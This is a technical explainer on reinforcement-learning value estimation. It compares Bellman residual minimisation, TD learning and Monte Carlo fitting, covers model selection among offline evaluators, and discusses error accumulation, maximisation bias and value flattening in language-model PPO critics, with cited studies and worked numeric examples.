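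In the experiment that varied the training data, the goal was a high value from one particular starting state. The sampled states were a mixture of that state and those an optimal policy visits, and the optimal policy's share was reduced from 1 to 1/25. Maximising the value directly worked equally well at every share. Minimising the residual worked as well only at a share of 1 and eventually no longer improved on the initial policy, although it still achieved the lower residual in every case. The theoretical guarantees for both methods weaken by the same factor as the sampled states diverge from those an optimal policy visits, so the guarantees alone gave no reason to expect that only residual minimisation would fail.

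### Beyond deterministic simulators

The off-policy failure can occur in any environment, because when transitions are missing from the data, an estimator can reach zero Bellman residual with wrong values. The robot experiments show that ordinary training of a flexible network finds such solutions. The size of the errors depends on the data, the discount factor and the network. An evaluator with only a few features could not fit so many transitions so closely, and it might be either more accurate or less accurate.

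FQE's advantage is harder to carry over because it relies on good predictions for actions that are not in the data. Similar movements of a robot's leg usually have similar consequences, but changing one digit in a proof can make it wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues expect residual minimisation to do worse in random environments than in the ones they tested. Monte Carlo fitting would also lose an advantage there, because each return would be a noisy label.

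Unlike these robot evaluators, a language-model critic evaluates a random policy, usually with γ = 1 and often with a reward that arrives only at the end. On-policy answers are easy to generate, and the three methods differed least in the on-policy setting. The robots earned rewards along the way, so the experiments did not test a single delayed reward. They also measured average value error rather than calibration.

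### Choosing among trained evaluators

In ordinary supervised learning, models trained with different settings can be compared by their error on held-out data. Fujimoto and colleagues cite three studies that tried using the TD error to choose among trained evaluators, by Alexander Irpan and colleagues (2019), Tom Le Paine and colleagues (2020), and Shengpu Tang and Jenna Wiens (2021). All three found it a weak guide to how well the resulting policies performed. Policy performance differs from value accuracy, since an evaluator's values can be badly wrong and still rank the best action first.

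Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that these failures do not rule out using the Bellman residual to select models. They suggest that earlier studies estimated it badly, used data with too little variety, or compared only candidates with large residuals. Their method trains a separate regression for each candidate to predict its average Bellman target, then measures the squared gap between the candidate's value estimates and that prediction on held-out runs. It selected well on tasks ranging from healthcare to Atari games, while competing methods did no better than chance on some of them.

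Errors in estimating the residuals cannot explain the robot results, because Fujimoto and colleagues computed the residuals exactly. Poor data coverage can explain the off-policy results, but not the results from the single complete run. The candidates also differ between the two papers, since Zitovsky and colleagues mainly select among estimates of the optimal values, while Fujimoto and colleagues compare training methods whose errors cancel to very different degrees.

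The regression has its own settings, including its function class, and *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that choosing this class is another unsolved selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues reply that a regression can be tuned using ordinary held-out error. Their approach still requires one regression per candidate, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

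Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, avoid the regression with a method called LSTD-Tournament. It multiplies a candidate's TD errors by each candidate's predictions, averages each set of products over the data, and scores the candidate by the largest average in absolute value. The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. Because it averages before taking the absolute value, random variation in the next state tends to cancel out instead of adding to the score.

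In the A, B, C example, selecting by squared TD error picks the wrong values of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 over the true values of 1/2, 1 and 0. The tournament picks the true values, which score 0 because their residuals are zero. The wrong values have residuals of −1/4 at B and 1/4 at C, and each run visits either B or C with equal probability. Multiplying these residuals by the true predictions of 1 and 0 gives an average of −1/8, so the wrong values score 1/8.

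Jiang and Xie cite a proof that data covering the policy and a candidate set containing the true value function are not enough to estimate a policy's value efficiently. The tournament's guarantee therefore also requires a condition on how the candidates relate to the data. The guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, as they often are after a small change in settings.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, address this by multiplying the TD errors by differences between candidates. Ideally, one would multiply them by the candidate's own value error. On suitable on-policy data, the average product is at least 1 − γ times the mean squared value error. For a constant overestimate of 1 with γ = 0.99, the product is 0.01, whereas the squared residual is only 0.0001. The value error is unknown, but if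 another candidate is nearly correct, the difference between the two approximates it. A penalty that grows with the size of the difference limits the influence of bad comparators.

They compared the selectors using 3,200 held-out transitions per problem. The first two columns below come from versions of Hopper that Liu and colleagues built with altered gravity and added noise. The last column covers four standard MuJoCo robots, with 60 FQE networks as candidates in each of 220 settings. Each entry is the average error in a policy's estimated value, measured in units of return for Hopper and as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies' values in the last column.

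| Selection method | Noisy Hopper | Noisy Hopper, poor coverage | Four standard robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Candidate differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |

Squared TD error was the worst method in every column. Its disadvantage was much smaller on the standard robots, where the dynamics are deterministic and the squared TD error is close to the squared residual. But all the errors there were large, and an error of 0.6 of the range between the best and worst policies is too big to rank most policies reliably. Poor coverage roughly doubled or tripled every method's error on Hopper.

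van der Laan and colleagues also tested a version that reweights the data towards the states the evaluated policy visits. It helped when about a tenth of the recorded runs followed that policy, but not consistently elsewhere, and they suggest the unweighted version when the weights are hard to estimate.

Another option is to change the residual. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) mixes the one-step residual with a two-step version, which compares each prediction with the next two rewards plus the prediction that follows them. With γ = 0.99, using only two-step residuals lowers the largest possible ratio of value error to residual from 100 to about 50. However, the two-step version is noisier on off-policy data, and choosing the best mixture from recorded data is itself a difficult selection problem.

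These methods are for settings where nobody can run the evaluated policy. The developer of a language model usually can run it, and can then choose among critics by their squared error against held-out outcomes. Noise in those outcomes does not bias the comparison. Suppose the model solves a set of problems 60% of the time, and two critics predict 0.7 and 0.8 for all of them. Their expected losses differ by 0.03, and with 100 finished answers the standard error of that difference is about 0.01.

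## How do errors grow when an estimator learns from its own predictions?

Bootstrapping copies errors in later predictions into earlier ones. If each fit adds a small error of the same sign, the errors can add up to a large one over a long run. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates makes this worse because it turns noise that averages to zero into consistent overestimates. On simulated robot tasks, shortening the chain of predictions has often helped much more than enlarging the network or the dataset.

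### A small error at every step

Suppose that at every state, training leaves the prediction above its target by the same small amount b. The value error is the discounted sum of the residuals still to come, so with H steps left it is

b + γb + … + γ^(H−1)b = b(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

or simply bH without discounting. For b = 0.01, this gives the following value errors:

| Steps left | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
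|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 9.82 | 40 |

The Bellman residual is 0.01 at every state in all nine cases. Discounting limits the total error, but only by giving distant rewards little weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its size, so an evaluator with that discount factor would give almost the same value whether or not the agent ever reaches it.

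The errors of 0.01 over 4,000 undiscounted steps add up to 40 only because they all have the same sign. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would typically add up to about 0.6.

An n-step target uses n observed rewards before a prediction, so a run of H steps needs only about H/n successive fits. If each fit is still off by b, the undiscounted error falls from bH to bH/n. For b = 0.01, H = 4,000 and n = 50, the error is 0.8 instead of 40.

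Summing more observed rewards in the target makes it vary more from run to run, which makes each fit harder. If the n recorded actions were chosen by a different policy from the one being evaluated, the target also partly measures that other policy.

### A combination lock with up to 4,096 states

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested for this accumulation with a simulated combination lock, a row of H states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step earns a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the last state, so a state's optimal value is minus the number of steps remaining. The network receives each state as a randomly assigned binary code, so the input does not reveal their order.

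One experiment compared deep Q-learning with one-step and 64-step targets on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states. On the longest lock, 64-step targets cut the chain of successive fits from about 4,096 to 64. Both versions used identical networks. Each had data that evenly covered its own kind of target, so missing transitions cannot explain the difference between them. Random transitions cannot explain it either, because the lock is deterministic.

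The two versions had similar TD errors, so their training losses differed little, but the one-step version had a much larger error against the true values. Its error grew with the distance from the end of the lock, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates gave the one-step version little or no improvement.

The lock is hard to solve because the predictions are least accurate where the agent needs the most accuracy. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the values of the two actions there differ by 1 out of about 4,000. In the 1,000th state they differ by 1,000, so even a large error would not change which action ranks higher.

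In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) used a version of the lock in which any state can be the goal. With 2,048 states and 64-step targets, the estimated distance between states at least 1,024 steps apart was off by 9.1 steps on average. This error is less than 1% of the distance, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two actions whose values differ by one step.

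A language-model critic trained with one-step targets on a 4,000-token answer has a chain about as long as the longest lock. The size of the effect may differ for text, however, because the random codes prevent the network from using similarities between states. Similar inputs could make each fit more accurate, but they also make errors of the same sign more likely.

### Robot tasks with a billion transitions

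Park and colleagues then trained policies for simulated robots on up to 1 billion recorded transitions, a thousand times the usual amount. In the recordings, robots walked to random places, pressed random buttons or moved random cubes. The trained policies had to reach specific goals, such as a particular arrangement of eight cubes. The two puzzle tasks were versions of Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours.

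The table gives success rates in percent after 5 million training steps. The first two methods learn values by bootstrapping and penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions. They use the same networks and differ mainly in target length, with n = 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. The third, SHARSA, also uses n-step targets, but one policy proposes a subgoal n steps ahead and another chooses actions to reach it.

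| Task | Transitions | One-step | n-step | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 96 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 71 |
| Humanoid in a maze | 100 million | 36 | 91 | 53 |
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 21 |

More data did not help the one-step method on the 20-button puzzle. Its success rate was 17% with 1 million transitions, 19% with 10 million and 100 million, and 16% with 1 billion. The n-step method did worse with 1 million transitions, at 0%, but reached 40% with 10 million and 71% with both 100 million and 1 billion.

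Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, improved the one-step method on some tasks but did not master them. Transformers also fell short of the shorter-chain methods on several tasks. Training for five times as long, using larger batches, and penalising large weights each helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks. Park and colleagues also tried residual minimisation, which never achieved more than trivial performance.

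One-step methods generally improved as the dataset grew when the task was shorter, with two cubes instead of eight or with 16 buttons. The same scripts generated the data for these tasks and the longer ones. A faulty implementation or a generally unsuitable dataset is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the longer tasks.

The robot results are weaker evidence than the lock that value errors accumulate, because the true values were unknown and the experiments measured success rates. Longer targets also carry information about distant rewards back to early states in fewer updates. On the cube task, the main obstacle seems to have been the policy. A method that learned no values and imitated the recordings using subgoals succeeded 27% of the time, while n-step value learning without subgoals never succeeded.

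### The highest of several noisy estimates

When an estimator learns the value of the best available actions, as in Q-learning, its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. Suppose every action is truly worth 0, but each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The true maximum is 0, so the target is too high on average even though no individual estimate is biased, an effect called maximisation bias.

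Bootstrapping passes the excess to the previous state's estimates, and choosing the highest of them adds a further excess. The bias from each maximum therefore corresponds to b in the formula above. With ten actions, noise of 0.01 and no discounting, this bias adds up to 15.4 over 1,000 steps. If the estimator evaluated a fixed policy with the same noise, its errors would average zero and typically be about 0.3 in size.

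This calculation assumes that the noise remains in the trained network. If the algorithm stores every estimate separately, keeps collecting data and lowers the learning rate suitably, the noise averages out and the bias eventually disappears. If a network is trained on a fixed dataset, further updates on the same data may never remove its errors.

The bias is also smaller when one action is clearly better, which is when the choice of action matters more. With two actions and unit noise, the bias is 0.56 when the actions have the same value, 0.20 when their values differ by 1, and 0.01 when they differ by 3.

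A double estimator uses one estimate to choose an action and a second, independent estimate to score it. A chance overestimate in the first therefore no longer raises the score. But the chosen action is sometimes not the best one, and the score then reflects that action's lower value.

A pessimistic target goes further by using the smaller of the two estimates for the chosen action. The table gives the average target for two actions with unit noise:

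| Target | Both actions worth 0 | Actions worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | 1 |
| Highest single estimate | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| Double estimator | 0 | 0.76 |
| Smaller of two estimates | −0.28 | 0.42 |

The double estimator is exact when the actions have equal values but too low when they differ, and the pessimistic target is too low in both cases. These underestimates also accumulate through bootstrapping. A designer may still prefer underestimates to overestimates, because a policy favors overestimated actions and avoids underestimated ones.

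In practice, the two estimates are not independent. Deep Q-learning usually chooses the action with the current network and scores it with the frozen copy, which shares many of its errors. Even separately trained networks learn from the same data. The double estimator therefore removes only part of the bias.

How much pessimism helps also depends on the task. Park and colleagues used the smaller of two estimates for the puzzles and cubes but the average of the two for the maze. Using ten value networks instead of two made almost no difference.

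The combination lock shows that maximisation bias and error accumulation are separate problems. Jeon and Lee point out that its two actions generally differ in value by far more than the noise, so choosing between them adds little bias, but the error still grows with distance. A critic that evaluates a language model's current policy has no maximum in its targets, because it averages over the tokens the policy might choose.

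### Errors that leak across walls

Even with on-policy data and no maximum, an error in one place can spread to states that a network would otherwise value correctly. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) called this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. They trained networks to estimate the value of a random walk in mazes with thin walls. The input was the agent's position, so two points on opposite sides of a wall had almost identical inputs even when their values were very different.

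Monte Carlo fitting blurred the values near the walls but was accurate elsewhere. TD learning made similar errors at the walls, then used the wrong values as targets for neighbouring states, whose predictions became targets in turn. In a maze with two separate rooms and a reward in only one, TD learning overestimated values throughout much of the room without the reward, where the true value was zero. It also seemed to underestimate values in the room with the reward.

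A simple chain of states, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, shows how far such an error can spread. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. From any state except 0, the policy moves up with probability p and down with a larger probability q = 1 − p. From state 0, it always moves to state 1. Suppose the evaluator must predict 1 at state 0 but can predict any value at the other states.

Monte Carlo fitting predicts 0 at every other state, because every observed return is 0. TD learning settles on a prediction of rˢ at state s, where

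r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4, the prediction ten states away is 0.05 for γ = 0.9, 0.64 for γ = 0.99 and 0.95 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, one unavoidable error spreads through the whole chain almost undiminished.

The residuals wrongly make TD look more accurate than Monte Carlo fitting. The TD predictions have zero residual at every state except state 0, where it is only 0.05 for γ = 0.99. Monte Carlo fitting has residuals of 1 at state 0 and −0.59 at state 1, although its predictions are exact everywhere except state 0.

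Penedones and colleagues explain the spread using a result by Yann Ollivier (2018). It applies to random walks in which each transition occurs as often as its reverse, a special case in which TD learning does descend a fixed loss:

(1 − γ) × mean squared value error + γ × half the mean squared change in value error between successive states

With γ = 0.99, the second term has 99 times the weight of the first. It is zero when every state has the same error, however large, so TD learning produces errors over a wide area to avoid an abrupt change in error between neighbouring states.

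This loss does not describe a language-model critic exactly, because generated text only gets longer. But the same kind of abrupt change can occur when a single wrong digit ruins a solution. If the critic cannot distinguish the correct digit from the wrong one, it gives both a score in between, and that score becomes the target for the previous token.

### Treating values as probabilities

Some researchers have tried to make value learning scale by replacing the squared error with a classification loss. Jesse Farebrother and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 in which the network predicts a probability for each bin in the range of possible values, and the probability-weighted average of the bins is the value estimate. Park and colleagues tried this early in their work on the robot tasks and saw no significant improvement.

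A simpler version worked better for them. When the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the value lies between 0 and 1, so it can be trained as a probability with binary cross-entropy. This loss penalises small errors more heavily when the target is close to 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 increases the loss about five times as much at a target of 0.05 as at 0.5. Goals thousands of steps away have low discounted values, so the policy depends on small differences between those values.

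This loss usually gave better policies than squared error, but the one-step method in the robot table already used it. The prediction that minimizes this loss is still the average target, so an error in the target carries over to the prediction, as it does with squared error.

### Joining shorter estimates

Divide-and-conquer methods shorten the chain by building estimates for long routes from estimates for shorter ones. They apply to tasks where the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If the environment is deterministic and the goal is d steps away, the value is γᵈ. The value of a route through an intermediate state is then the product of the values of its two halves, and the best route's value is at least as high.

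*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) uses these products as training targets. Each round can double the distance covered, so a 4,096-step route needs as few as 12 rounds after the network has learned the single steps. The method takes the intermediate state from the part of the recorded run between the start and the goal. Its loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the prediction towards the highest products without a search for the exact maximum.

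That preference can bring back maximisation bias. Jeon and Lee tested it on the lock, where every intermediate state along the route gives the same true distance, so any preference among them comes from noise. The asymmetric loss produced larger errors over long distances than a symmetric one, but the symmetric loss did not consistently improve success on the robot tasks.

Their own method, DCRL, always splits a recorded run at its midpoint and uses a symmetric loss. It trains on short segments before the longer ones that depend on them. A separate n-step objective combines parts of different runs to find shorter routes. They compared it with other methods on three of the robot tasks, each with 1 billion transitions. The entries are success rates in percent:

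| Method | Humanoid in a maze | Puzzle, 20 buttons | Puzzle, 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| n-step TD | 78 | 92 | 53 |
| Monte Carlo fitting | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |
| DCRL | 93 | 100 | 87 |

The TD methods here use a different algorithm from those in the earlier table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Monte Carlo fitting was as good as n-step TD in the maze but much worse on the puzzles. It learns how long the robot took to reach a state in the recorded data, which may be far longer than necessary when the robot was pressing buttons at random.

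*Transitive RL* attributes its advantage over one-step TD to fewer rounds in which errors can accumulate. Jeon and Lee's analysis complicates this explanation. For a distance of 2,048 steps and n = 64, their upper bound on the error is 31 times the error of a single fit for both n-step TD and midpoint splitting. Splitting takes only five rounds, but each round adds together the errors of two halves.

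The two methods differ in how long accurate values take to reach the longest estimates. The n-step chain needs 31 rounds in sequence, and until they are complete, some predictions learn from wrong targets. The order of training therefore matters. When Jeon and Lee trained DCRL on long segments before short ones, its success rate in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. On the 2,048-state lock, midpoint splitting trained in random order had an average error of 9.14 steps, almost the same as n-step TD. When it was trained in order, its error barely grew with the length of the lock.

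TD learning is still useful alongside these methods. On its own, n-step TD solved most of the maze and 20-button tasks. *Transitive RL* only matched the best n-step version on each task, though it didn't need to tune n. Removing the n-step objective from DCRL lowered its average success on ten standard tasks from 68% to 45%.

Random transitions cause a further problem, which *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a teleporter. It sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, one of them one step from the goal and the other ten. With γ = 0.99, the true value before teleporting is 0.938. The divide-and-conquer rule treats the transition to the nearer place as one the agent can choose, so it gives 0.980, the value of a guaranteed two-step route, and more data would not correct this error.

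Chowdhury and colleagues add a one-step TD target, which averages over the states an action can lead to. It also gives a target to pairs of states that never appear in the same recorded run and so have no intermediate state to use. Their combined method had the highest average success rate across 19 tasks, some with random transitions. These methods still require a goal, and *Transitive RL* leaves open whether the approach extends to tasks with general rewards.

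## When is fitting to true outcomes the worse choice?

Monte Carlo fitting is the worse choice when outcomes are rare, noisy or delayed and different runs pass through the same states, because TD learning can then share data between runs. Language-model critics that learn from outcomes also make predictions that barely change within an answer, even where the chance of success rises or falls sharply. But there is little evidence that bootstrapping would fix this, and the most successful fixes so far still train on outcomes.

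### The noise in a single outcome

An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.25, so a single outcome differs from the true value by 0.5. Averaging n outcomes from the same state divides the variance by n. If a reasoning step lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.45, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 runs started before the step and 800 started after it.

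For rare events, the error relative to the event's probability p matters more than the absolute error. The standard error of an average over n runs, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing it to 10% takes 100 runs when p = 0.5, but about 10 million when p = 0.00001.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) compares the two methods by this relative error. Monte Carlo fitting must follow every run to its end, whereas TD learning can use short pieces of runs. Suppose the rare event requires passing five stages in a row, each with probability 0.1. TD learning in effect multiplies five estimated probabilities. With 4,500 short runs from each stage, or 22,500 in total, the product also has a relative error of about 10%. Monte Carlo fitting needs 10 million complete runs to reach that error. The reduction depends on having data from the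 later stages, which ordinary runs seldom reach.

Waiting for outcomes also delays learning. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of a driver who expects a 30-minute journey home. Twenty-five minutes in, the driver is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. TD learning can raise the original estimate towards 50 minutes at once, but Monte Carlo fitting can't change it until the driver gets home.

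Outcomes from another policy are even harder to use. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps, and the policy under evaluation always takes the first. About one run in 1,024 matches the evaluated policy at every step. Importance sampling, the standard correction, multiplies each outcome by the ratio of the run's probabilities under the two policies. Matching runs get a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero, so the average is right in expectation but extremely noisy. One-step TD learning on state-action pairs avoids these ratios because only the next action has to come from the evaluated policy.

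### Eight episodes and two answers

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B without reward, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

Both methods give B a value of 3/4, since six of the eight visits to it ended in a reward of 1. Monte Carlo fitting gives A a value of 0, the only return that followed it, while TD learning gives A 3/4, because A always led to B.

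The Monte Carlo answer fits the data perfectly at A, where the TD answer has a squared error of 0.5625. Which answer forecasts better depends on the Markov assumption, which says that the future depends only on the current state. If the assumption holds, a run that came through A has the same prospects at B as any other, so all eight outcomes are evidence about A. Monte Carlo fitting uses only one of them. If A's true value is v, the expected squared error of the Monte Carlo estimate is v(1 − v), eight times that of the TD estimate.

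When each state has its own estimate, repeated TD updates on a fixed dataset give the values that would be correct if the observed transition frequencies were the true probabilities. If the process is Markov, these values should predict new runs better than the Monte Carlo values, even though they fit the runs in the dataset worse.

If passing through A causes failure in a way that B's description does not record, A's true value is 0 and the TD estimate is wrong. With more runs in the same proportions, the TD estimate would stay at 3/4 and the Monte Carlo estimate at 0. We cannot tell from the eight episodes which case applies, because even under the Markov assumption a run through A would fail a quarter of the time.

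With a milder violation, the better method depends on the amount of data. Suppose runs through A succeed half the time, but the average success rate over all visits to B is 0.55. With plenty of data on B, TD learning has a squared error of 0.0025 at A. Monte Carlo fitting has an expected squared error of 0.25/n after n runs through A, so it becomes more accurate only after 100 such runs.

### When runs share states

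Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, work out how large TD learning's advantage can be. In their example, a seller tests 100 designs for a web page. Visitors who click go to the same checkout page whichever design they saw, and a few of them buy. Monte Carlo fitting estimates each design's value from that design's sales alone. TD learning multiplies the design's click rate by a sale rate estimated from everyone who reached the checkout, across all designs.

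Suppose that 1,000 people visit each design, 10% of visitors click, and 5% of those who click buy, so each design makes about five sales. The Monte Carlo estimate then has a relative standard error of 45%, compared with about 10% for TD learning, which uses 10,000 checkout visits pooled across designs. Monte Carlo fitting would need about 18 times as many visitors to be as precise. But if a misleading design attracts clicks from people who never buy, TD learning overestimates its value because it uses the shared sale rate.

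Comparing two designs is even easier for TD learning. An error in the shared sale rate scales both values by the same factor, so it cannot change which is higher. Critics are used similarly, because policy training depends on the differences between the values of alternative actions.

Cheikhi and Russo tested both effects on a random process with five states in each layer, where every step leads to the next layer. With 2,000 runs of 120 steps, the mean squared error of the TD estimates was about a fifth of the Monte Carlo error. For estimates of the difference in value between two starting states, the TD error was up to 100 times smaller. The Monte Carlo error in that difference grew in proportion to the length of the run, while the TD error stayed constant. Once runs from the two states reach a common state, TD learning uses the same estimate for the remainder of both runs, so any error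 in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

They prove that the reduction in error depends on how often runs from different starting points reach common states, which they call trajectory pooling. If the runs never meet, TD learning has no advantage. The theory covers large samples and a separate estimate for every state, so it leaves out the errors of function approximation. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) shows that these errors stay local under Monte Carlo fitting but spread under bootstrapping.

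Text is an awkward case for this theory. A language model's state is everything written so far, so the Markov assumption holds. But once two answers differ by a word, they never share another state. Cheikhi and Russo note that such rich states can remove the benefit entirely. A critic can still share data between answers if its network represents similar partial solutions in similar ways. This carries the same risk as the common checkout page, because solutions that look alike may have different chances of success.

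### Between one step and the whole run

TD(λ) covers the range between one-step TD learning and Monte Carlo fitting. Its target is a weighted average of n-step targets, where the n-step target has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ and the complete observed return has the remaining weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step target, and 1 gives the complete return.

Suppose the predictions along a short run are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and the run ends with a reward of 1. With γ = 1, the target for the first prediction is as follows:

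| λ | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on the outcome | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising λ makes the target depend less on predictions that may be wrong and more on a noisy outcome. The best λ depends on whether the prediction errors or the noise is the worse problem, and it may change as the predictions improve.

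Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses the same weights to judge actions. PPO increases the probability of actions with a positive advantage, meaning those that do better than the policy's average. With TD errors written as prediction minus target, the estimate is

Âₜ = −[δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …]

Adding Âₜ to the old prediction gives the TD(λ) target, so the same calculation can provide training signals for both the policy and the critic. In the example with λ = 0.5, the advantage is 0.825 − 0.6 = 0.225.

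Many developers of reasoning models set both γ and λ to 1. If the only reward, R, arrives at the end, then at every token the advantage is R − V̂(sₜ) and the critic's target is R, so training the critic is Monte Carlo fitting.

### The same label for every token

When a critic is trained on final outcomes, every token in a correct 5,000-token answer gets a target of 1, even in steps that nearly ruined the solution. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions of critics trained this way change much less within an answer than the true values do. They call this value flattening.

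Their explanation starts from the loss on one answer. Let v₁, …, v_T be the predictions at its T tokens and v̄ their average. Each error splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero by the definition of v̄, which leaves

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

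The first term compares the average prediction with the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any change in the prediction between tokens, even when the true value changed.

Even with this penalty, the true values have a lower expected loss than flat predictions. Suppose a model begins with a 0.5 chance of success and then picks, with equal probability, a sound method with a 0.9 chance or a flawed one with a 0.1 chance. A critic scores the solution before and after the choice. The true values have an expected loss of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a flat 0.5, because their better fit to outcomes outweighs the penalty. With enough data and a flexible enough network, Monte Carlo fitting would still recover the true values.

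Limited data makes it hard for the critic to learn where the chance of success changes within an answer. For any single answer, the loss is smallest when every prediction equals the outcome, so one answer contains no evidence of where the change occurred. The critic can learn this only by comparing answers with different steps, but long answers to the same problem soon diverge.

Li and colleagues suggest a second cause. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and training on each one changes its weights in nearly the same direction. Thousands of labels from one answer therefore contain far less information than thousands of independent labels would, and together they move all the predictions for that answer towards one value.

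To estimate the true values, they restarted the model at 19 points in each of 64 answers and generated 128 to 256 continuations from each point. These estimates often jumped between neighbouring points, while a PPO critic's predictions stayed nearly level and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The same flattening occurred in a simulated maze with known values, where the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew and the training settings stayed fixed.

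In 2016, giving one label to many similar states also caused a problem for the Go program AlphaGo, though the problem was memorisation rather than flattening. Its value network predicted the winner from a board position, and successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. When David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

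Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, resembles AlphaGo's. They apply the critic's loss at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and add a fourth at 95% in answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The label is still the final outcome. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the mean squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The values were centred on each answer's average, so these figures measure how well the critic follows rises and falls within an answer, not whether its overall level is right. The error was also measured at the same points SP³O trains on.

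The policies improved too, with a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths tests rising from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. But placing the three training points at random gave 36.6%, slightly worse than training on every token. Random placement also limits the variance penalty to three predictions, so the penalty alone cannot explain the gain. The spacing of the points and coverage of the answer's end seem to matter more. Without the extra point at 95%, 18.3% of answers were repetitive, compared with 1.1% when it was included.

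### Getting the direction of change right

With γ and λ both at 1, the difference between the advantages of two successive tokens equals the critic's predicted change in value:

Âₜ − Âₜ₊₁ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

A critic that predicts a rise where the true value falls therefore gives more credit to the mistake than to the token after it. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. During PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model, they sampled 512 answers at each of five checkpoints. They estimated the true value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the critic's predictions moved in the same direction as these estimates between neighbouring points.

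The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so it did no better than chance. In one answer, the model followed a correct step with the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Noise in the reference values could be part of the problem, but it is not the main explanation. With 128 continuations and a true value near 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.06, so estimates of small changes often have the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues repeated the test using only changes larger than one standard error. In a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, a standard critic's accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 51.2% under this stricter test.

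Their method, Tracking-Value PPO or TPPO, makes the critic predict changes and add them up. It relies on Bayes' rule. If V is the current probability of success, the odds of success are V/(1 − V). Writing token a multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)

The ratio is how often the model writes that token in runs that later succeed, divided by how often it does so in runs that later fail. At V = 0.5, the odds of success are 1. A token three times as common in successful runs as in failed ones raises the odds to 3 and V to 0.75. If the next token is nine times as common in failed runs, the odds fall to 1/3 and V to 0.25.

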